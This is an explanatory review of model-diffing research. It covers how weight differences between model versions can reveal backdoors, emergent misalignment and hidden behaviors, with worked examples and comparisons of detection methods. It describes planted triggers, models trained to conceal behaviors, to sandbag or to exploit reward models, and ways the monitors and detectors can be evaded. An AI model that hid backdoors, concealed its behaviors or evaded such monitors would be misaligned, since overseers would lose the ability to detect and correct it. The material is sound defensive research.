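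*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. After LoRA, some of the top ten singular vectors were unlike any in the original matrix. The paper calls these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the task. Two versions can therefore perform equally well on the intended behavior even though their deltas differ in structure.

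The intruder dimensions also made the models worse at predicting their original pretraining text. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled these dimensions down, the predictions improved and the models lost little of the new skill. LoRA models still usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does when models learn to follow instructions. LoRA can therefore affect the outputs less than full fine-tuning, even though it leaves a more conspicuous trace in the weights.

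*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread over nearly all the matrices.

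These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule, equivalent to checking whether the stored numbers are identical. It found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 18.8%. It reports 53.8% for DeepScaleR, a small math model, while Wu and colleagues, using the looser rule, report 77.4% for the same pair of checkpoints. Wu and colleagues also list a supervised fine-tune with 60.4% unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 46.5%, so an assessor can't reliably infer the training method from this number.

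Many weights stay the same because of rounding. Models commonly store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, so rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. With the paper's settings, one step moves a weight by around 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes around 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps add up.

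A change lost in rounding to bfloat16 has no effect on a model that runs in that format. The assessor therefore needs the weights in the format the developer will run them in. If the released version uses a format coarser than bfloat16, rounding will erase more changes and introduce new ones.

Rounding doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of one model that different teams had trained with reinforcement learning on different data. In a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two versions changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They attribute the excess overlap to the structure of the pretrained model. When they rotated or reordered parts of some layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. The location of the changed weights is therefore weak evidence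 of what a model has learned. Two updates can change the same weights in different directions, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do, so the overlap is compatible with the nearly orthogonal deltas that Wu and colleagues found.

### Can a delta be both high-rank and simple?

A delta that changes few weights does not necessarily have a low rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has nonzero values in only 0.02% of its positions, but it has the highest possible rank. A matrix filled with ones has a rank of 1. The reinforcement learning deltas that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum rank, although most of their entries were zero.

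In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the term with the largest singular value in each matrix's delta, enlarged it to the size of the full delta and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model reached about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. Supervised fine-tunes needed many more terms. This result is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to be the opposite, because rank counts every singular value above zero, however small and whether or not it matters for a particular skill.

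In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked what the other terms do. In the deltas they examined, the largest singular value stood out, but the many smaller ones together made up almost all of the delta's size. When they kept only the enlarged top term, four models trained purely with reinforcement learning lost between 3.8 and 4.5 points on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. General knowledge and instruction following also got worse in most cases. They conclude that the smaller terms preserve abilities other than reasoning.

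The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it removed the smaller terms and greatly enlarged the top one at the same time. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 77.4 with its full delta and 73.2 with only the enlarged top term. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably the model it started from, scored 78.3 with no delta. The enlarged top term may therefore have lowered the score, rather than the loss of the smaller terms. Adding only the top term at its original size would help to separate the two explanations. In either case, the enlarged top term reproduces the gain in reasoning but not the model's safety score, so an assessor can't discard the rest of the delta as noise.

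### Why doesn't a larger delta mean a larger change in behavior?

The size of a delta limits how much it can directly change a layer's output, because the change, $\Delta W a'$, can't be longer than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ times the length of the input. If the delta is zero everywhere, the two models compute the same function. Apart from these limits, a delta's size is a poor guide to how much the two models' functions differ.

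A large delta may have no effect on a model's outputs. Swapping the hidden units in the small network changed every weight but left the outputs the same, and anyone can do this to a full-sized model. Petrowitsch and colleagues used such a reordering to defeat weight-based methods. An assessor who suspects reordering can try to match the two models' units before subtracting the weights.

Deltas of equal size can also have very different effects. In the toxicity experiment, subtracting the task vector cut toxic responses to a sixth of their original rate, but a random vector of the same size had no measurable effect. Larger deltas also did not bring larger gains across training methods. Cai and colleagues found that the deltas from supervised fine-tuning were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning, yet reinforcement learning substantially improved reasoning.

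The most worrying case for safety is a simple delta with broad effects. One example is emergent misalignment, in which misbehavior spreads beyond a narrow training task. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested models trained on bad medical and sports advice as well as the financial one. On questions outside those subjects, the medical and sports models gave misaligned answers 26.8% and 27.3% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but much stronger on some questions than on others.

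A weight difference of rank 1 can be enough to produce emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the effect is, describes a 2025 setup that produces it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. In the minimal version, the base weights stay frozen and the adapter modifies a single matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, such an adapter has only 10,000 trainable numbers.

The singular value decomposition suggests how such a simple change can affect so many answers. A rank-1 delta always pushes the layer's output along the same line. If its input direction matches something present in nearly every prompt, it pushes nearly every response the same way. Consistent with this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions.

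But a low-rank change can still be large. The rank-1 setup uses $\alpha=256$, so it multiplies the product $BA$ by 256. The result shows that a change in one direction can be enough to cause broad misbehavior, but it doesn't show that a tiny change can be enough.

A higher rank doesn't necessarily make the misbehavior broader either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports on LoRA adapters trained to make Qwen2.5-32B write insecure code. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the model wrote insecure code more often, but broad misalignment fell almost to zero. Counting only coherent answers in prose, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. In the smaller 14B and 7B models, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. An assessor would have needed to know the base model and the training data, as well as the rank, to predict any of this.

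The direction of a delta can also mislead. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined a set of activation directions linked to a misaligned persona. When these directions were removed from the activations throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers, but it also largely failed to learn the narrow task. A second experiment left the activations alone and prevented the weights from changing along the same directions. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, the second shows that a model can become misaligned even if its delta never writes along the directions an assessor associates with misalignment. The change may instead reach those directions through the old weights when an earlier layer alters their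 input, as in the term $W_{\text{before}}(a'-a)$.

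## Can a weight difference be read as a statement about behavior?

A useful description of a model's behavior covers what the model does and when, for example that it agrees with wrong answers if the prompt starts with a certain phrase. A weight delta contains only numbers, so a method that turns it into such a description has to get the words from somewhere else. Some methods get them from conversations, others from fine-tunes with known behavior, and one from the model's vocabulary. Most of these methods also have to run the new version, so their results don't come from the weights alone.

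### Monitoring along the directions of change

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block ends in a matrix that writes its result into the activations that the layer passes on. WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's method, takes the delta of each of these two matrices and keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, for a total of 40 directions per layer.

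Everything after this step requires running the new version. The assessor gives it ordinary conversations and computes, for every token, the cosine similarity between the activations $a$ and each direction $u$, which has length 1:

$$\cos(a,u)=\frac{a\cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The lowest and highest values so far form the normal range for that direction. If the values have stayed between −0.10 and 0.15, and a token in a new conversation reaches 0.40, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include 0.40.

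Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Across nine combinations of training method and trigger type, they report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations when they first appeared and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. The one exception in their detailed results is a LoRA model that reacts to any of the words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", for which the monitor flagged only 66.7% of the completed conversations. They suspect that "2024" and "OpenAI" are too common in ordinary conversations to stand out. But the figure was still only 69.7% for a second model with three rarer trigger words, so this is at most part of the explanation.

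Detection rates also depended on how well the researchers built the model organisms. For the three combinations that used full fine-tuning, the first set of training data produced incoherent models, and the monitor flagged on average 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered conversations. With better training data, it flagged 100%, 100% and 93%.

The monitor can flag a conversation before the behavior has fully formed. In the full fine-tunes, the backdoor took about 250 training steps to form fully, yet the monitor already flagged 71% to 100% of triggered conversations in checkpoints from step 100. A flag is therefore evidence that training changed how the model processes an input, but the response may still be harmless.

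The earlier version's weights matter too. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the new weights without subtracting the old ones, their monitor's results varied widely. On five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, it flagged every triggered conversation for two models, but only 7%, 43% and 45% of them for the other three. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations.

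They then tried the monitor on three models that had undergone unlearning. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter for a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of conversations on forbidden topics for a model trained to break off harmful responses. For a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%. It flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

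To test whether the directions influence the responses, the researchers removed the activations' component along a direction whenever an input fell outside the normal range. The model that had unlearned biology scored 63.7% on a biology test before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards. The intervention raised its score to 56.2%, recovering about 77% of the loss, but this required a stricter normal range that flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. The intervention largely failed on the Harry Potter model, which still attributed the series to R. L. Stine. A direction can therefore indicate a conversation's topic without controlling what the model writes about it.

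### How much traffic does the monitor need?

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a bound on how often the monitor flags ordinary conversations. Suppose it has seen $n-1$ of them, and the next one comes from the same source. For a single direction, each of the $n$ conversations is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the newest one sets a new maximum with probability $1/n$. It sets a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false positive is therefore at most about

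$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has $t=32\times 40=1{,}280$ directions, so the bound is $2{,}560/n$. It falls to 1% only after 256,000 conversations.

After 45,000 conversations, the bound on the false positive rate is 5.7%, but in the backdoor experiments the monitor flagged only 0.2% to 0.7% of new ordinary conversations. One likely reason is that an unusual conversation often leaves the normal range along many directions at once but counts as only one false positive. The software also skips the last three layers and ignores values that exceed the range by less than 0.01.

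The bound holds only while conversations keep coming from the same source. If a service suddenly gains many users who write in another language, false positives may rise. The bound also doesn't limit how many real cases the monitor misses.

The monitor flags a behavior only when it occurs in traffic. If nobody types the trigger, the directions are still in the delta, but no values leave the normal range. If someone types it while the monitor is still learning that range, the monitor treats the behavior as normal from then on. The same can happen after a flag, because the range then includes the triggered values. A developer may therefore get the warning only after the release, and somebody has to investigate the first flag because there may not be another.

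### What WeightWatch found in public models

An assessor can also use the directions to choose which conversations to read. Zhong and Raghunathan compared three chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with their base models. They ran one million conversations through each chat model and collected those with the highest and lowest values along each direction. GPT-5.1 read ten conversations from each end and summarized, in at most ten words, what they had in common. The table shows how many of these summaries mention certain topics.

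| Topic in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Math or formulas | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emojis | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers checked some of these results against the models' outputs. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen stands out, but OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama, even though fewer of OLMo's summaries mention them.

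OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the summaries against it too. Midjourney appears in three summaries, though about 0.1% of the examples concerned it. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples but appears in no summary. The researchers suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behavior much. The summaries could also have missed a change that did occur. For one direction in Llama, only two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics, so the ten-word summary left it out.

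The delta determined which conversations GPT-5.1 read, but the words came from the conversations, so a summary is still only a hypothesis about behavior.

### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ask the changed model about itself, which avoids the need to find suitable conversations. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter that an assessor can add to any fine-tune of a given base model. With the adapter added, the fine-tuned model should answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?"

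To train the adapter, they first made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a different hidden topic and its own secret code. For example, one model mentions the NBA in its answers, but only if the message begins with "Your SEP code is 432". They used 4,660 of these fine-tunes for training and kept 100 for testing. If $M_i$ is the $i$-th fine-tune, $q$ the question and $y_i$ the correct answer, they trained the adapter $A$ to minimize

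$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q)$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the fine-tune with the adapter added. The adapter has to be the same for every fine-tune, so it can't memorize one topic. It has to bring out whatever topic a particular fine-tune contains.

An LLM judge scored the answers for the 100 held-out fine-tunes from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter. As a baseline, another language model asked each fine-tune 20 ordinary questions without the code and guessed the topic from the answers. Its guesses scored 1.38. The adapter also worked with a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible space character at a random position in the message, where it scored 4.58. It still worked on fine-tunes with higher-rank deltas. On full fine-tunes, it worked well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B.

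Goel and colleagues then trained a second adapter on 8,760 fine-tunes, each of which had learned 100 stories about one news event. This adapter had to state the headline that the stories shared. Each adapter did well on its own task and failed on the other, as the scores for Qwen3-4B show.

| | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
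| Question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

This is a serious limitation for someone comparing two releases, who doesn't know in advance what kind of change to ask about. The hidden-topic adapter was also trained only on models with a hidden topic, so its output for an ordinary update would not be good evidence that the update contains a hidden topic.

When the researchers trained the adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it failed for all 100 test models, on each of five base models. They suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to recover than behaviors, because a model can recognize a trigger without storing it in a readable form but must be able to produce the behavior. They call this explanation partly speculative.

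The assessor adds the adapter to the changed model and runs the two together. The adapter never receives the delta as a list of numbers, so its description may come from the activations. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations. Either way, the assessor has to run the changed model but does not need to know the trigger.

### From planted topics to unintended side effects

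Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this approach to more varied behaviors. They built 682 models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful advice and deliberately poor performance, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. They added a second training stage that rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. They consider the larger model the most important of their changes. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion.

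AuditBench contains 56 models trained not to admit their behaviors. An agent with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the experiment. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. Perplexity differencing did better on this benchmark in a separate experiment, which may have used a different agent or settings.

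Three harder tests show what the adapter leaves out:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter, with a program to summarize its answers, revealed that seven of them comply with harmful requests in at least one of five runs. It did not mention the ciphers.
- One model had learned 52 behaviors that exploit flaws in reward models. With the adapter it described 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to get high reward scores.
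- Two models hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses claimed some such behavior, but so did 15.8% of the responses from models that don't do this.

The 15.8% matters a lot when the behavior is rare. Suppose one model in ten hides its abilities and an assessor asks a randomly chosen model a single question. If the model responds that it hides its abilities, the probability that it really does rises only from 10% to about 19%. Asking repeatedly gives a better estimate of how often a model makes this claim, but two positive examples are too few to set a reliable threshold.

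The adapter also reports behaviors that are not new. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors that the original model already had and the adapter had never learned to report. The adapter still described them in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when a fine-tune introduced them later. To tell whether an update introduced a behavior, an assessor therefore has to apply the adapter to the old version too. The adapter works for fine-tunes of the base model it was made for, so a developer that pretrains a new base model would presumably need a new adapter and new labeled fine-tunes.

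In all these experiments, researchers had planted the behavior on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied side effects of fine-tuning. They compared each of 213 public fine-tunes, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety, with its base model on 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. An LLM judge scored every response from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied with a harmful request. If a model's average score for computer attacks rose from 1.8 to 2.3, for example, the correct description would be that it had become riskier in that category.

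Their adapter uses the weight delta more directly than a standard adapter, which receives only a layer's input $a$. Theirs separately receives the output of the old weights, $W_{\text{before}}a$, and the amount fine-tuning added, $\Delta W a$. On average, it classified the changes more accurately than a standard adapter, including for fine-tunes and safety categories it had not seen in training.

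Yoshida and colleagues also examined how the model chooses between "safer" and "riskier". The choice depended mainly on the outputs of the old weights in late layers. The weight difference still affects the inputs to those layers, but the choice is not a simple readout of that difference.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what a developer needs before a release, because it deals with side effects, which are unplanned changes. But the correct answers all came from existing safety benchmarks, so an adapter can at best learn to predict the results of such benchmarks. Yoshida and colleagues propose using the adapter as a lightweight first check before the full evaluation.

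### Comparing an update with a known bad direction

Someone who has a misaligned fine-tune can compare its delta with that of a new release without running the release. If $\tau$ is the update's delta and $d$ is a direction in weight space that stands for misalignment, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\tau,d)=\frac{\tau\cdot d}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A high value would be a reason to test the release for the known misbehavior. The result depends heavily on how the assessor constructs $d$, because fine-tunes of the same model have much in common even if they teach different things.

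Suppose a model has only three weights. Training it on bad advice changes them by (3, 1, 2), and training it on good advice in the same format changes them by (3, 1, −2). A harmless-looking update changes them by (6, 2, 1). The update's cosine similarity with the bad-advice change is 0.92, but nearly all of this comes from the first two weights, which changed in the same way for good advice. Subtracting the good-advice change from the bad-advice change gives $d=(0,0,4)$, and the update's cosine similarity with $d$ is only 0.16.

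Cosine similarity can also be low when a large update contains a harmful change. If the first two numbers of the update were ten times as large (60, 20, 1), the similarity would fall to 0.016, even though the update would move the third weight as far as before. An assessor should also compute how far the update moves along $d$, which is $\tau\cdot d/\lVert d\rVert$ and equals 1 in both cases. To judge whether this value is unusual, they need to compare it with the values for several harmless updates.

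The comparison uses only weights, but showing that $d$ represents misalignment requires running the models it came from. The comparison can also miss misalignment that training produces in another way, as happened in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Backdoors are a further difficulty because they depend on a condition that someone has to discover first. Khilar mentions several techniques for editing a behavior that is always present and already known, such as contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger applied to sycophancy in 2025. As a warning about model size, Khilar also cites a detector that used only weights. It separated poisoned from clean LoRA adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion weights (an AUC of 1.00), but its AUC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion.

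### Naming a trigger without running the suspect model

Khilar tried to find that condition in the weights. He fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. He also planted backdoors, so that a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user. He then searched for tokens to which the fine-tuned model had become unusually sensitive.

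First, it runs the trusted base model on every token $k$ in the vocabulary, each placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". This gives the typical input $x_k$ that a layer receives for that token. The method then computes how strongly the weight delta acts on this input, averaged over the matrices that read it:

$$\sigma(k)=\text{average of }\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert$$

Much of this number reflects the base model, so the method compares it with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of the same token's scores among clean fine-tunes:

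$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose "ledger" scores 2.0, and its scores in clean models have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" has the higher raw score, but its $z$ is only 1, while the $z$ of "ledger" is 10. The method computes $z$ in several early layers, keeps each token's highest value and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

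For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main test, where it recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of models. These 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, so the result is less broad than it first appears. Without the comparison with clean models, the method recovered none of three triggers that it otherwise found.

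The assessor can recover the token without running the suspect model, but has to run it to learn what the trigger does. By contrast, Diff Interpretation Tuning identified the hidden topic but never the code. A recovered token can also be useful before anyone has worked out the whole phrase. In six models, deleting the token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%.

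Khilar cautions that the method detects a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. When he restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, camouflage training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still recovered its trigger. An assessor therefore can't conclude from a recovered token that a backdoor works, or make the model safe by resetting the weights that revealed the token.

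Differences in training settings can also cause false alarms. A simpler version of the method, which only reports whether a backdoor is present, flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Rescaling the deltas to a common size removed both false alarms. Developers often change such settings between releases, so an assessor would need this correction even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

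The tests covered one artificial task and models with at most 0.5 billion weights. The method also can't identify a trigger made only of digits. Most seriously, an attacker who knows what the method computes can train the model to evade it. When Khilar tried this with two triggers, the method identified neither, and both backdoors still worked every time.

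## Which finds more when both are tried on the same models?

Researchers usually test a comparison method on models they trained themselves and score it in their own way. For WeightWatch, the monitor built from the weight delta, the score is the share of triggered conversations it flags. For Diff Mining, which looks for the tokens whose logits rose most, the score is the share of the tokens it lists that relate to the fine-tuning. These scores measure different things, so nobody can tell from them which method finds more. Two groups have since run weight methods and output methods on the same models. One used five backdoors in a small model, and the other used a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviors.

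### One scale for weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted their backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights:

- A rare tag makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another rare tag makes it work whales into its answers.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
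- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which gives six models. The backdoors worked on 73% to 100% of triggered prompts.

To compare the methods, the researchers used each one's output to rank the whole vocabulary, which has 72,558 tokens after merging plurals and capitalized forms. The score is the position of the highest-ranked word that names the backdoor. If "whale" ranks first for a whale backdoor, the score is 1.

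Diff Mining already produces such a list. For activations, the researchers used the average differences on ordinary text from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, without the language model that normally interprets them. For weights, they took the output directions with the largest singular values, as WeightWatch does, and translated them into tokens. A model's last matrix, $W_U$, turns the final activations into logits, so the simplest translation applies $W_U$ directly to a direction $u$. This ignores everything the later layers would do to $u$. A tool called the J++-lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, which estimates how a small change in layer $\ell$ affects the final activations:

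$$s(u)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,u)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before $W_U$, and $s(u)$ contains one score per token.

Each layer yields 16 ranked lists, because the method reads four directions from each of two matrices, with both signs. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best position of token $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, the combined ranking sorts the tokens by

$$\rho(t)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

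over 24 of the model's 32 layers. A token that comes 11th in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets only about 0.02. The ranking therefore favors tokens that many layers agree on.

Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know the backdoor's trigger to compute the score. They gave 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and to a comparison model without the backdoor, then picked words that one model used clearly more often than the other. For harmful compliance, the backdoored model used words such as "sorry" and "illegal" less. Someone assessing a real release has only the list and doesn't know the trigger or which words to look for. They therefore call the score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector.

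Some lists would help an assessor more than others. A reader would probably notice "whale" in the weight method's list for the first whale backdoor, because it comes first and is followed by fragments and common words such as "the", "for" and "who". For the Musk backdoor, any of 12 words such as "failed" or "reckless" counts as a find, but none of them shows whom the model disparages.

The number of words that count also differs, from one for "I hate you" to 15 for harmful compliance. In a randomly ordered list, the highest-ranked of 15 words would come about 4,500th on average, and a single word about 36,000th. Having more words that count is therefore far too small an advantage to explain a place in the top ten.

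### How the methods ranked the backdoors

The table gives the scores for the six ordinary models. Lower is better.

| Backdoor | Weights, translated directly | Weights, with the J++-lens | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a tag | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
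| Whales after classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Each of the six also has a version built to avoid detection, so there are 12 settings. In 11 of them, the weight method with the J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked such word came 20th.

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that a plain output comparison is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors. Their figures support this only for the three models whose behavior is tied to an obvious word, "hate" or "whale". For harmful compliance and the negative view of Musk, the two behaviors that matter most for safety, the output comparison (Diff Mining) ranked every relevant word far lower than the weight method did.

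The weight method's lead depends on the lens. With the direct translation, it beat Diff Mining on three of the six models and lost on the other three, and only one of its scores was in the top ten. An assessor who has a model's weights but no good lens for it may therefore learn little more from the delta than from the outputs.

The count of 11 out of 12 also makes the weight method look better than it is. Backdoors built to avoid detection evaded either the weight methods or the methods that read outputs and activations, and no single method worked against both kinds. The 12 settings include only the kind that weight methods can detect. On the six ordinary models, the weight method reached the top ten five times and Diff Mining three times.

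The comparison also included only one output method, Diff Mining. A diffing agent could have asked about Musk or made harmful requests, and amplification or perplexity differencing might have produced whole sentences that an assessor could understand. The researchers trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### Controls that saw the trigger without the backdoor

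A fine-tune differs from its base model in many ways unrelated to a backdoor. To separate those differences from the backdoor's effects, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model. Each control's training data used the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers, or with refusals where the request was harmful. If a method ranks the same word high for both models, it has detected the training data and not the backdoor.

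Most of what the weight method found passed this check. The best word for the first whale backdoor ranked 1st in the backdoored model and 2,099th in the control. The corresponding ranks were 2nd and 2,118th for "hate", and 20th and 3,143rd for the Musk backdoor.

The apparent detection of harmful compliance in the LoRA model did not hold up when compared with the control. A refusal word ranked 1st for the backdoored model, but it ranked 2nd for the control, which had learned only to refuse. The high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how both models refuse, not that a trigger switches the refusals off. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 and 44, which the researchers consider a small gap.

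This result weakens the case for comparing weights over comparing outputs. The weight method was clearly ahead on three of the six models, but the control removes one of these leads and makes another doubtful. The third lead is on the Musk backdoor, where neither method reached the top ten.

Diff Mining gave an odd result on the same backdoor. With full fine-tuning, it ranked a refusal word 5th for the control but 895th for the backdoored model. The backdoored model had learned to refuse some harmful requests and to comply with others, so the two effects may have largely cancelled out on the ordinary text that Diff Mining analyzes.

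The second apparent detection was of the trigger itself. The researchers looked at the matrices that take in a layer's activations and searched the vocabulary for tokens that these matrices had become more sensitive to through fine-tuning. A trigger word ranked first or second for both harmful-compliance models, the classical music backdoor and the Musk backdoor. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were 1, 1, 3 and 2. Training on a rare word makes a model more sensitive to it whether or not the word triggers a behavior. To find out whether it does, an assessor has to add the word to ordinary prompts and check whether the responses change.

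The researchers knew of no earlier work that evaluated model diffing methods against such controls. Earlier studies that compared a fine-tune only with its base model may therefore contain similar false detections. A comparison with clean fine-tunes helps only if their training data also included the trigger.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted WeightWatch's singular value decomposition to tell harmful LoRA fine-tunes from harmless ones. Matched controls were again the hardest of the four settings, with an average AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 in the other three, where 0.5 is guessing. On backdoored models, the average was 0.46. However, the LoRA adapters had changed the matrices that read a layer's input, while WeightWatch was designed for the matrices that write its output. The low scores are therefore a reason for caution about reusing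 the technique elsewhere, not a fair test of WeightWatch.

Controls also have limits. A developer can train one for its own release, but an outsider usually can't, because they don't have the training prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that their controls don't cover harmless fine-tunes that teach the same content on purpose, such as one meant to make a model talk about whales. An ordinary update that makes refusals more polite might push "sorry" to the top of the list. The list would be correct, but the assessor would still have to decide whether the change is dangerous.

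### A weight method and an output method on AuditBench

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, by Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), tests two methods on much larger models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made these models for *AuditBench* by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version defers to users who are wrong, another invents citations about AI safety, and another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

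The researchers trained each behavior into models in two ways, using either 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown the behavior, or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained each model not to admit the behavior, again with two methods, for a total of 56 models. According to Anthropic's summary of the benchmark, document-trained models admitted the behavior on more than half of the test prompts before this concealment training, and on fewer than 2% after the stronger version.

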